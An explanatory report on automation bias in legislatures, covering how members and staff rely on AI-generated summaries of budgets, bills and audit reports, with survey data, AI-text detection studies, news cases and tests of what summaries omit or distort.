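# Automation bias in legislatures: AI-generated summaries, budget analyses and the safeguards for human judgement

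## What automation bias is and how legislatures check budgets and audits

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and to discount, or fail to look for, information that contradicts it. Research on it began with pilots using automated cockpit aids. It now concerns parliaments because legislators and their staff use AI tools to summarise bills, budgets and audit reports that they have little time to read.

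The government writes the budget and spends the money. The legislature's review is the main chance for someone outside the government to examine the budget before the spending starts. If members know the budget only from an AI summary and accept it without checking, any mistake or gap in the summary passes into their questions, amendments and votes.

### Errors of commission and omission

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI risks. They conclude that the bias, already known from older and simpler systems, persists with AI tools. Its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

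Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

An AI summary of a draft budget might state that the roads programme loses 100 million, when the transport ministry's table shows that the money has moved to a regional fund and total spending on roads stays the same. A member who proposes an amendment to restore the 100 million without opening the table makes a commission error. The summary might also leave out an annex containing a government guarantee for a state airline's debts. If nobody on the committee asks about the airline as a result, that is an omission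 error. Omission errors are probably harder to catch, because a knowledgeable reader may notice that a figure looks odd, but nothing in the summary points to the missing guarantee.

### Where the concept came from

In the 1990s engineers were automating more of the work of flying, partly to reduce human error, and psychologists began to ask what new errors automation caused. Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in 1997. They defined misuse as over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse as neglect of automation, often after too many false alarms. They defined abuse as automating a function without regard for the effects on the people who work with it. A parliament that bought a summarising tool and left its researchers to catch the mistakes in whatever time remained would be a fairly good example of abuse.

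Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, tested whether automation makes people less watchful. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated monitor that prompted them about events on their instruments. These students were told that the monitor could fail but that the instruments were always right. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The monitor gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

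The aided students still gave more correct responses overall than the unaided students, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, so the aid was worth having even though it made its own failures harder to spot. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, but this doubt did not lead them to check it when it was wrong.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained automation bias by the way people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people take attention away from the one that a machine appears to be handling. They found the bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. A member of a finance committee, who also has to deal with constituents, party meetings and other bills, faces this kind of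 competition for attention.

Time pressure alone may not explain automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some experiments in which people relied on automation more when short of time and others in which they relied on it less. The 2010 conclusion about training doesn't settle the question for today's tools either. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which making people think slowly and deliberately counteracted some mental shortcuts. Procedures that do this, such as having people record their own view before they see the machine's, are called cognitive forcing.

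### Aversion, selective adherence and appropriate reliance

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is as good as the alternative or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. The model was the better forecaster in all five. Yet participants who had seen it perform, and therefore make some errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. A committee clerk who refuses to use AI summaries after finding a wrong total in one may be showing algorithm aversion, but the clerk is right to refuse if the summaries are worse than what the clerk would otherwise use.

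Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. An opposition member might accept a summary that reports waste in a ministry, but check the source when a summary praises the ministry. Automation bias on its own would lead the same member to accept both. Because people in a legislature already hold party positions, the two could easily occur together and would be hard for an observer to tell apart.

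Appropriate reliance, the desirable alternative, means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this, and they stress that agreement with the machine is a poor measure. Someone who accepts every line of a summary that is 95% accurate will score well without exercising any judgement.

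They also separate reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system whether or not they trust it. A legislator can sincerely say in a survey that AI is not to be trusted and still vote after reading only the AI summary.

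### From the budget proposal to the public accounts committee

The scope for such reliance depends on what members have to read and when. The budget process is similar in most democracies. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the government proposes a budget, parliament reviews it and sets spending limits, and the government then spends within them. Auditors later examine the accounts and report to the legislature.

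Each year, usually before the new fiscal year begins, the executive proposes a budget, which sets out its plans for spending and revenue. According to ParlAmericas, a network of legislatures in the Americas, the legislature must then scrutinise and debate the proposal and, depending on the system of government, may amend it or propose alternatives. The proposal usually includes an overview, which takes a day or two to read, and estimates for each department, which can fill hundreds more pages. The detailed appendix to the US President's budget is usually more than a thousand pages long.

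International standards give the legislature at least two months to examine the budget before the fiscal year starts, according to *Influencing the Budget* (2022) by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), which works to strengthen parliaments. WFD considers this short enough that members should try to influence the budget earlier, while the government is still drafting it. SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the European Union, is slightly more demanding. Its scoring scheme, *Parliamentary scrutiny of the annual budget*, awards one point for two months of debate and a second point for three.

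**Committee review.** Committees do most of the close reading. Specialist committees, such as those for health and defence, examine the estimates in their own fields, and a budget or finance committee examines the whole budget. SIGMA gives credit where the specialist committees send written comments to the finance committee before the full chamber debates the budget, and also where an independent fiscal body reports to parliament before the vote.

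In some countries that help comes from a parliamentary budget office, a non-partisan body that gives the legislature fiscal analysis independent of the executive. Canada's has about 40 staff and produces nine regular reports a year, according to the OECD's *The work of the Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer*. Two of the nine analyse the budget and the autumn economic statement, and four follow the estimates. The office also receives between 11 and 48 research requests a year from members and committees. Most are for help interpreting financial documents the government has already published. Members can now ask a chatbot for this kind of help and avoid the queue at the budget office, where the OECD says analysts are under sustained pressure all year and the office finds it hard to turn requests down.

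When the budget comes to a vote, members have the bill and any committee reports in front of them. Their power to change the bill varies widely. The US Congress can rewrite the President's proposal, while parliaments on the British model have much narrower powers to amend. If a legislature hasn't approved the budget by the start of the fiscal year, the government seldom shuts down, because most OECD countries have a reversionary budget that applies until the new one is approved.

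British-style parliaments also tend to vote on budgets after the fiscal year has begun. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Joachim Wehner, a scholar of public budgeting, traced the habit to medieval England, where parliaments delayed the vote because they wanted the king to spend his own money before they taxed anyone. Wehner saw no good reason to continue it.

**Spending.** During the year, the government reports on what it has spent and may submit supplementary estimates, which are requests to change the amounts that parliament approved. These documents are usually shorter than the budget, but they keep arriving, and committees have to fit them in among other business. Budget offices and committee staff are again the main source of help.

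A supreme audit institution is the national body that audits government accounts, and it usually reports to the legislature. It may produce one large report on the year's accounts and many smaller ones on particular programmes, anything from a few dozen pages to several hundred. In a few countries, including Belgium and Brazil, it also examines plans while the government is still preparing the budget. According to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), a common weakness of these institutions is that they cannot enforce their own recommendations. They depend on legislatures and others to press the government to act on them.

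**The public accounts committee.** That pressure usually comes from a committee that examines audit reports and questions officials about them. Its deadline is looser because no fiscal year is about to begin, but hearings are scarce, so the committee has to choose which reports deserve one. The auditors who wrote a report can often brief the members on it. Many US state legislatures have their own evaluation offices. More than half of the offices that answered a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), *Ensuring the Public Trust* (2025), date from before 1975, and the oldest, in Texas, dates from 1929.

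Scrutiny at these stages was uneven before anyone used AI for it. The International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2025*, which covers 82 countries, scores legislatures out of 100 on how well they oversee the budget. Rwanda's legislature scored 64 in 2017 and 47 in 2025. According to allAfrica, the survey linked the decline to committee reporting and to the timing of the budget's submission and approval. The Philippine legislature's score fell from 81 to 58 in two years, according to the Inquirer's *PH tops Southeast Asia in budget transparency*. Given such swings, a drop in the quality of scrutiny after a parliament adopts AI would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

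### How a language model produces a summary

Most summarising tools run on a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The software breaks text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The model computes these probabilities using billions of numbers, which its developers adjust by training it on a very large body of writing.

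No step in this process compares the finished summary with the budget. Some tools add a separate check or attach a page reference to each sentence, but the references help only if readers look them up.

The risks of an AI summary depend heavily on whether the tool has the document. When a researcher uploads the budget and asks for a summary, the model can reproduce the correct figures from the text, so the main risks are in selection and wording. One is decontextualisation, in which a summary keeps a headline fact but drops the caveat or comparison that a reader needs to interpret it. For example, "Health spending rises 4%" is decontextualised if the summary omits the budget's forecast that prices will rise 6%. A decision flip occurs when such a change leads the reader to a different decision from the one the full document supports.

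A document may also be too long for the tool to process at once. The tool may then summarise it in parts and summarise those summaries, or it may fetch only the passages that resemble the user's question. If it doesn't fetch the annex, its answer cannot include the airline guarantee described there.

The researcher might instead ask what this year's budget does to hospital funding without attaching any documents. If the tool does not search the web, the model answers only from patterns it learned in training, which people loosely call answering from memory. Those patterns may reflect last year's budget, newspaper articles about it, or budgets in general, and training may well have ended before the government published the new budget. The tool can still return a confidently worded paragraph with figures, some of which may be hallucinations, meaning content the model made up.

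As *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, invented content of this kind is often plausible and well phrased, and people without expertise struggle to detect it unless they have another source to check against. Fluency may make detection harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that the smooth explanations accompanying a model's answers make those answers seem more credible. An answer drawn from the uploaded budget can look exactly like one the model produced from memory. A member who receives the answer in a colleague's briefing note has even less chance of knowing which it is.

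### Three forms of human supervision

Parliaments usually answer such worries by promising that a person will stay in charge. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the association of national parliaments, distinguishes three arrangements this could mean.

With a human in the loop, a person mediates every decision the system makes, so somebody reviews each budget summary before anyone uses it. The IPU regards this as the highest level of human control but accepts that it is not always feasible, particularly where a system handles large volumes of material.

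With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is in development and monitor it once it is running. For example, staff might test a summarising tool on old budgets before releasing it, then monitor its performance without reading every summary.

Human in command is the broadest of the three. It covers the economic, social, legal and ethical effects of using the system at all, and can include gathering public feedback. A parliament with this kind of control might let members use AI summaries for background reports but not for the estimates they are about to vote on.

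The IPU also asks for more frequent human checks on AI-generated content, though the people doing the checking are open to automation bias too. A researcher who approves forty summaries in an afternoon satisfies a rule that requires human review, but might not notice that a summary leaves out an annex.

### What nobody has yet tested on legislators

No published experiment appears to have measured what sitting legislators decide when given an AI summary of a budget, so the case that automation bias affects their decisions has to rest on evidence from related settings.

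Surveys of legislators and their staff study the right people, but they mostly record use and attitudes, and attitudes are an unreliable guide to how much people rely on AI. Tests of AI summaries show what is lost or changed for any reader, but not whether the reader would notice. The evidence on that comes from experiments on other people who receive automated advice, including public officials. The choice of participants limits these experiments, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The results may apply better to a newly elected member than to a finance committee's veteran adviser, although Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts too.

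Studies of people reading company reports and other financial documents involve the task most similar to reading a budget. Documented failures show that AI errors have reached public decision-makers, but not how often. Trials of safeguards, also mostly with people outside parliaments, indicate which ones might be worth trying in a parliament.

Unlike people in most of these settings, a member of a legislature who repeats a false figure faces opponents with every reason to check it. This scrutiny may make commission errors rarer than they are in the laboratory. It offers less protection against omissions, since opponents working from similar summaries may well miss the same annex.

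## Surveys and reporting on how legislators and their staff use AI

Legislatures have adopted AI quickly, and many use it to summarise documents. The evidence comes from surveys, software that detects AI writing in parliamentary texts, and interviews with members and staff. None of it measures over-reliance, because that would require knowing which AI answers were wrong and whether people accepted them anyway.

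### What European parliaments report

COSAC (2026), a conference of the EU affairs committees of EU countries' parliaments, surveyed the national chambers and the European Parliament about their AI tools. Replies were due by 9 February 2026, and COSAC received 36. Most cover a single chamber, but Austria, Ireland and Spain each sent one reply for both of their chambers. Five chambers had no plans to use AI.

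| Question | Chambers answering | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do you use AI tools for? | 30 | Drafting or summarising documents 18; research 16; translation 14; analysing legislative proposals 5; tracking EU legislation 2 |
| What are the main risks or challenges? | 33 | Accuracy or reliability 26; data protection, legal or ethical concerns 22; budget 16; lack of tools suited to parliaments 11 |
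| What benefits have you seen? | 33 | Easier work processes 25; time saved in drafting or research 24; lower costs 8; better access to legislative information 6 |
| Whom have you trained? | 36 | Staff only 18; staff and members 7; training planned 5; nobody 6 |

Chambers could choose several answers, except on training. Drafting and summarising were a single option, so some of the 18 chambers that chose it may not use AI to summarise documents. The five chambers that use AI to analyse legislative proposals are the two Belgian chambers, the French and Italian senates and Malta's parliament. None of the AI questions mentioned national budgets or audit reports.

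Most chambers know that the tools make mistakes. Spain's parliament told COSAC that people must supervise AI summaries to correct hallucinations, and the Czech lower house reported "serious concerns about the reliability of the responses obtained". The Czech chamber also said that it was still considering AI tools, yet it appears among the 18 chambers that draft or summarise with them, perhaps because its staff use tools that it has not formally adopted.

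Awareness of errors may not offer much protection, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator also doubted their automated aid and followed it anyway.

A comparison of COSAC's lists shows that, of the 18 chambers that draft or summarise with AI, six had trained their members, eight had trained only staff, and four had trained nobody yet. Members' lack of training matters more because they can use chatbots on their own phones, without trained staff reviewing the output. The officials who fill in a questionnaire for a whole chamber are unlikely to know how often members do this.

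Most of the benefits that chambers reported concern speed, though the German Bundestag mentioned better-quality output and the Danish parliament thought its tools were too new to judge. COSAC did not ask how chambers used the time saved on summaries, which could go into checking them or reading the originals more closely.

### What American staff and members report

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed legislative staff in the United States in 2024 and found that 20% used generative AI in their work. A year later the figure was 44%, its programme principal Will Clark said in Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025).

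These percentages represent very few people. The 2024 survey had 79 responses from 40 states, so 20% is about 16 respondents. Sixteen respondents also said their office had an AI policy, and the number was the same in 2025. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, which supports legislatures, gives the share of offices with a policy as 20% in 2024 and 23.5% in 2025. If 16 respondents were 23.5% of the total, about 68 people answered the 2025 survey, and about 30 of them used AI.

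A rise from 16 people to 30 is probably too big to be chance, even in samples this small. It is harder to say whether the respondents resemble other staff. Clark suspects the true figure is higher, because the survey counts only people willing to admit using AI. It could also be lower, if AI users are more interested in answering questions about it.

Legislators and their staff have used AI for summaries from the start. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (Clark, 2024) lists summaries of bill reports and talking points among the things they produced with ChatGPT.

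Surveys of members themselves are rarer. Forty of the Ohio General Assembly's 132 members answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Most of them used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Answers from the other 92 members could easily change these results.

The consulting firm Penta Group ran a much larger survey of federal policymakers between February and April 2026. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that 27% of the 2,060 respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and that six in ten used AI at least once a day. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes a sample that includes officials in the administration and federal agencies, and "key opinion formers", as well as members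 of Congress and their senior staff, so the 27% is not a figure for legislators alone.

Another of Penta's figures suggests that AI's influence is hard to measure by asking people about it. About 42% of respondents said they use AI for background research on policies and issues. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 15% of respondents research issues with AI but do not say that it informs their perspective. Some of them may use it only to find documents, which they then read, while others may be underestimating its effect on them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

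Questions about trust have a similar limit, because people may rely on a tool they distrust. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes a YouGov survey of more than 100 British MPs, whose trust in AI varied significantly by use. About 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

### Detecting AI writing in parliamentary texts

Some people won't admit to using AI, and others don't know that a colleague used it. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, avoided both problems by looking for signs of AI in what the British and Swedish parliaments published.

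The researchers began with 1,400 texts in each language from before mid-2021, when public chatbots did not exist. Google's Gemini model summarised each text. Gemini then wrote new texts from all the Swedish summaries and half of the English ones, and an OpenAI model wrote texts from the rest of the English ones. This gave the researchers human and AI texts on the same subjects.

A fairly simple program used these pairs to learn a weight for each common word and two-word phrase. The weight is positive if the word or phrase is more typical of the AI texts (such as "United Kingdom") and negative if it is more typical of the human ones (such as "UK"). To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights and labels the text as AI writing if the total is zero or more. In a test on material not used in training, it correctly classified 95% of English paragraphs and 97% of Swedish ones.

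The researchers then ran the program on texts from 2021 to April 2026, both whole and paragraph by paragraph. They ignored borderline totals for individual paragraphs to reduce false alarms.

| | Whole text classified as AI | At least one paragraph classified as AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 session | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 session | 6.5% | 9.4% |

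The earliest figures are effectively the false-alarm rate, since hardly anyone could have used a chatbot then. Subtracting the British false-alarm rate of 2.35% leaves about 13% of texts in 2026 with some AI writing. The researchers also searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", and found no text that disclosed AI use.

Only the Swedish texts are motions, meaning proposals from members, although Suvanto and colleagues use the term for all of them. The British texts are written statements from Hansard, Parliament's official record. These statements normally come from ministers, who use them to announce decisions or report on their departments' work, so the British figures are mostly evidence about how the government writes. The Swedish figures are better evidence about legislators, and they also show a clear rise.

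Neither set is strong evidence of how much legislators rely on AI. One member may have checked every line of a flagged motion, while another may have written a speech by hand after reading only an AI summary of the budget. The program would correctly classify that speech as human. In Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026), Suvanto warns that AI text is often so well written that authors may miss its errors. This is plausible, but the study examined the texts' language, not their accuracy.

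### Summaries before votes and in debates

Evidence on how members read bills comes mainly from interviews. Some Kansas legislators had asked chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. Several blamed the pace of the session. In one week of February 2026, the state's House of Representatives voted on 113 bills in two days. Even if each day lasted ten hours, members had less than 11 minutes per bill, including debate and voting.

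Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who prefers to read the testimony herself, thought many colleagues were turning to chatbots because "they have no other choice". Nick Hoheisel, a Republican who uses chatbots, said they had given him made-up information, especially about case law, and urged colleagues to "double and triple check their work". His advice is good but hard to follow with only 11 minutes for each bill.

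In these conditions, even an imperfect summary could leave a member better informed, since that member might otherwise have read nothing and voted with the party. There is more reason for concern if AI summaries replace close reading by members, or summaries by legislative staff, which Sawyer Clayton pointed out were already available.

South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff of any US state, and its legislators have been unusually open about using AI. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes a speech by Representative Al Novstrup on 5 February in favour of wider access to ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine, which some people promote as treatments for COVID-19. Novstrup told the House that he was not qualified to judge the question. He then read out parts of an AI summary from a Google search, adding that one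 always had to be sceptical of such things.

Novstrup expressed doubt about the summary but still used it as evidence. This resembles automation bias, but Hult does not report that the passages were wrong or that they changed anyone's vote. Novstrup also named the source, so colleagues could discount it. Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator, thought that standards had slipped over the past year and that members should have done their research before a bill came up for final passage.

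AI can also help members question what other people tell them. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, uses it to check lobbyists' statements during committee hearings and says she has caught some of them lying, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). A committee could check the statements of officials defending a budget in the same way. But if the tool is wrong, a member may accuse an honest witness, and a hearing leaves little time to check its answer.

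During a hearing in April 2026, Senator Angus King of Maine asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about wind and solar capacity before pressing the US energy secretary on cancelled projects. Larreal (2026) reports in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* that King is careful with Claude's analysis but finds it very useful for data. Relying on a chatbot more for data than for analysis is sensible if the figures come with a link to an official table, but not if the model produces them from its training data alone.

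AI use is widespread in Congress. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen members and staff, most of whom did not know the rules for using it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and about half are in use.

The article also describes how a member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff used Claude to summarise an amendment to the annual defence bill and pasted the reply into the public record, along with a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". These appeared in the first line, so it seems that nobody read the summary carefully before filing it. This is about the closest the reporting comes to documenting unchecked AI output in a legislature, although the rest of the summary may have been accurate.

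A Republican aide told the Post that he uses Copilot to write appropriations amendments, which change how much the government may spend. His subcommittee had also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write members' questions. If the AI's suggested questions leave out a programme, members may never ask about it. This would be an omission error, and it would not show in the hearing record.

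Idaho's legislative staff office teaches its researchers to prepare budget summaries with ChatGPT. McNally describes a training exercise from April 2026 about funding for a state treatment centre. Staff ask the chatbot to find the relevant section of the appropriation bill, compare the bill with the legislature's budget book, and draft a one-page summary for the committee that sets the state's budget. They then check every figure and statement by hand. The exercise shows that AI-assisted summaries are a realistic part of budget work, but it does not show how often staff complete these checks when they have little time before a hearing.

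### The nine-out-of-ten rule

Some members have devised their own tests for when to believe a chatbot. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, runs all his draft bills through Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Roe told Hult that he asks the same question ten times. He concludes that the tool isn't working if he gets ten different answers, and that it is "doing its job" if nine of the ten are very similar. The Economist reports that he sometimes repeats a prompt up to a hundred times.

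The first half of the rule is sound, because ten conflicting answers cannot all be right. The software picks each token partly by chance, so answers tend to vary when none is much more probable than the others, and asking again can reveal this.

The second half doesn't follow. When ten witnesses who saw an accident separately agree, that is good evidence because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Roe is closer to asking one witness ten times. All ten answers come from the same model, so their agreement shows how strongly the model favours an answer, not whether the answer is true.

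Suppose a member asks how much the new budget gives to hospitals, and the model's training ended before the government published it. The model might give last year's figure 95% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least nine out of ten attempts produce this wrong figure is

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.91.

The first term is the chance that all ten attempts give last year's figure, and the second is the chance that exactly nine do. The wrong answer therefore passes Roe's test about 91% of the time.

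Suppose that on another question the model gives the right answer 70% of the time and a variety of wrong ones otherwise. The same calculation with 0.7 in place of 0.95 gives about a 0.15 chance of passing, so the test would reject this tool about 85% of the time, even though its most common answer is correct.

Asking more times doesn't help with the hospital figure. If the member asks a hundred times and requires 90 matching answers, the wrong figure passes about 99% of the time. Asking repeatedly within a single conversation is probably worse, because the model's earlier answers influence later ones.

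The rule is even weaker for summaries. If a tool never fetches the annex containing the airline guarantee, all ten summaries will omit the guarantee and still agree with one another. Two summaries can also look similar to a busy reader while giving different totals.

Roe's rule could still be better than asking once. It screens out the answers that vary, and if these are wrong more often than the stable ones, the answers that pass will be more reliable on average. The size of the improvement depends on how often the model is consistently wrong, which a member can find out only by comparing some of its answers with an independent source. Roe told Hult that he also cross-checks answers. If he checks them against the statute book or an official report, that gives him better evidence than the nine matching replies.

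Going back to a chatbot after it makes an error can produce another error. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, asked one about an obscure legislative issue, and it cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he pointed this out, the chatbot apologised and attributed the law to North Dakota, where it does not exist either. McCullough was well placed to notice because the council maintains the state's legal code. Few members know a budget as well as he knows the code, but they can check a doubtful figure against the estimates.

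## Tests of what AI summaries leave out or change

An AI summary can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. Suppose an environment agency's budget rises from 400 million to 420 million, while inflation is 3%. The agency has also taken over flood forecasting from another ministry, at a cost of 30 million a year. The summary "Funding rises 5%" is accurate but leaves out both inflation and the added work.

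But flood forecasting takes 30 million of the new total, leaving 390 million for the agency's existing work, 2.5% less than last year. After 3% inflation, that buys what about 379 million (390 ÷ 1.03) bought a year ago, a real fall of about 5.3%. A member who wants to protect the agency might support the budget after reading the summary and oppose it after reading the table of transfers.

The fault here is an omission, but a summary of the same budget could also contain invented content, a wrong figure or a change of emphasis.

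| Fault | Text of the summary | Text of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "The increase pays for 200 new inspectors" | Nothing about inspectors |
| Wrong figure | "Funding rises to 402 million" | 420 million |
| Omission | "Funding rises 5%" | The same rise, plus the transfer and the inflation forecast |
| Changed emphasis | "The agency is one of this year's winners" | A higher total, but less money for existing work |

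The faults in AI summaries overlap, because leaving out a caveat usually changes the emphasis. Invented content and wrong figures are easier to test for than omissions, since a tester can compare each sentence of the summary with the budget. To find an omission, the tester has to decide which of the budget's thousands of facts belonged in the summary, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

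### Tests on bills and other documents

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes the official summaries of bills for the US Congress, has tried using AI to reduce its backlog. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that less than 3% of the AI-generated summaries met the service's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Legis1 puts the total number of summaries at 3,000, which means fewer than 90 met the standards.

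The Congressional Research Service (CRS) test is the most relevant to legislatures. The AI tools performed very poorly, but the result is hard to interpret. Legis1 describes the standards as standards of accuracy, while FedScoop does not specify what they covered. An official summary might also fail because of its length or style, which would not mislead readers. CRS was telling the committee that $1.6 million would help it hire AI specialists and obtain a specialised model, so it had some reason to stress the weakness of the tools it had tried.

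Developers also test their models on bills. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a test with 3,269 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each bill's summary with a reference summary, grades its accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, and checks for hallucinations. Developers can easily repeat such a test for every new model, but the grading model will probably miss any omission that the reference summary shares.

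AI judges have a more general problem with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, argues that they check what a note contains but miss what it leaves out. One judge in commercial use had instructions not to flag missing information as an error. A supplier using such a judge could truthfully advertise a near-perfect score for a tool whose summaries leave out the flood forecasting transfer.

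Wrong figures also remain common in some tests. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator compared 51 AI summaries of clinical trials with their sources and scored six aspects of each from 1 to 3. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, the second-lowest score, because numerical results were often imprecise or incorrect. An average that low means at least 18 of the 51 summaries lost marks for accuracy. The sample is small, and a second annotator might have scored it differently. Still, a trial result, like a budget figure, means little without its unit, period and point of comparison.

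An Australian test on parliamentary documents is now mainly of historical interest. Amazon Web Services ran it in January and February 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial regulator. According to the regulator's description, quoted by interest.co.nz, Meta's Llama 2 model summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Five of the regulator's employees then marked these summaries and human-written ones, without knowing that some came from AI.

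*Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reports that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI summaries 35. The markers found that the AI missed key points and sometimes gave incorrect information, and that checking its work could take more time than the AI saved. The regulator's chair told senators that the AI's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", though Amazon's draft report stated that some of the summaries contained misleading information.

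Llama 2 is several generations old, and the testers spent only a week adjusting it and its instructions, so the scores are a poor guide to current tools. The design is still good, and a parliament could reuse it by having a current model and its own researchers summarise the same audit reports, then asking committee staff to mark the summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. No such test on budgets or audit reports appears to have been published.

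### When a summary changes the decision

A low score for a summary doesn't show whether its faults would change anyone's mind. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this more directly with financial documents. They used 297 transcripts of companies' calls with investors and 300 quarterly filings, taking from each filing the section in which managers discuss the results. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. The main experiment had three steps:

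1. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, reduced each document to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.
2. Two other models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, each read the full document three times and the summary three times. On each reading, they estimated the probability that the evidence pointed to a share return below −5% in the next quarter, above +5%, or in between.
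3. The researchers averaged each model's three estimates and took the most probable outcome as its decision.

They then calculated how often decision flips occurred. For N documents,

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[decision from summary ≠ decision from full document].

The bracketed term is 1 if the two decisions for a document differ and 0 if they match, so the formula gives the proportion of documents with a flip.

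The flip rate for filings averaged 31.5% across the two deciding models. Some of these flips were unrelated to the summary, because a model's answers vary a little each time it reads the same text. To measure this variation, Lee and colleagues had the models reread the full filings, and 7.0% of the decisions changed. For the calls, the rates were 24.9% with summaries and 5.7% with rereading.

A small shift in probability can flip a decision. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to the middle outcome and 40% to a large gain after reading the full filing, but the reverse after reading the summary. The decision flips, although each probability has moved only 10 percentage points. In the experiment, summaries of filings shifted the probabilities by an average of about 15 points, and rereading shifted them by 5.

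Models made the decisions, so the 31.5% does not estimate how often a summary would change a legislator's vote. The rate for people could be higher or lower. The models were told to ignore anything they already knew about the company, whereas an adviser who remembers the government reorganising flood forecasting would be suspicious of "Funding rises 5%". But a hurried person may skip a caveat that a model would take into account.

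A flip may also improve on the decision based on the full document. Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this by comparing a commercial system's forecasts of share returns with the actual returns. Forecasts based on ordinary summaries matched the actual returns about 13% less well than forecasts based on the full documents, while those based on summaries from the researchers' most careful method matched them 8.3% better. The ordinary summaries lost information that mattered, but a good summary may be more useful than the full text, at least to a forecasting system.

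### Missing context and how to keep it

Lee and colleagues had a model split each filing into facts and sort them into three groups to find out what the summaries had lost. Headline facts carry the main message, such as a rise in sales. Context facts affect how to interpret a headline fact, for example by showing that the rise came from a one-off order. The rest are boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The drop was smaller for the calls, which are shorter and fit more easily into 20 bullet points.

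This pattern suggests that losing context causes flips, but the summaries lost other things too. To test the effect of context separately, the researchers added some of the missing context facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. For the filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with only 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. The extra length can't explain the difference, so missing context does seem to matter. It explains only part of the problem, since 63% of the flips remained. The evidence is weaker for the calls, where adding context restored 33% of decisions and adding the other facts restored 19% to 27%.

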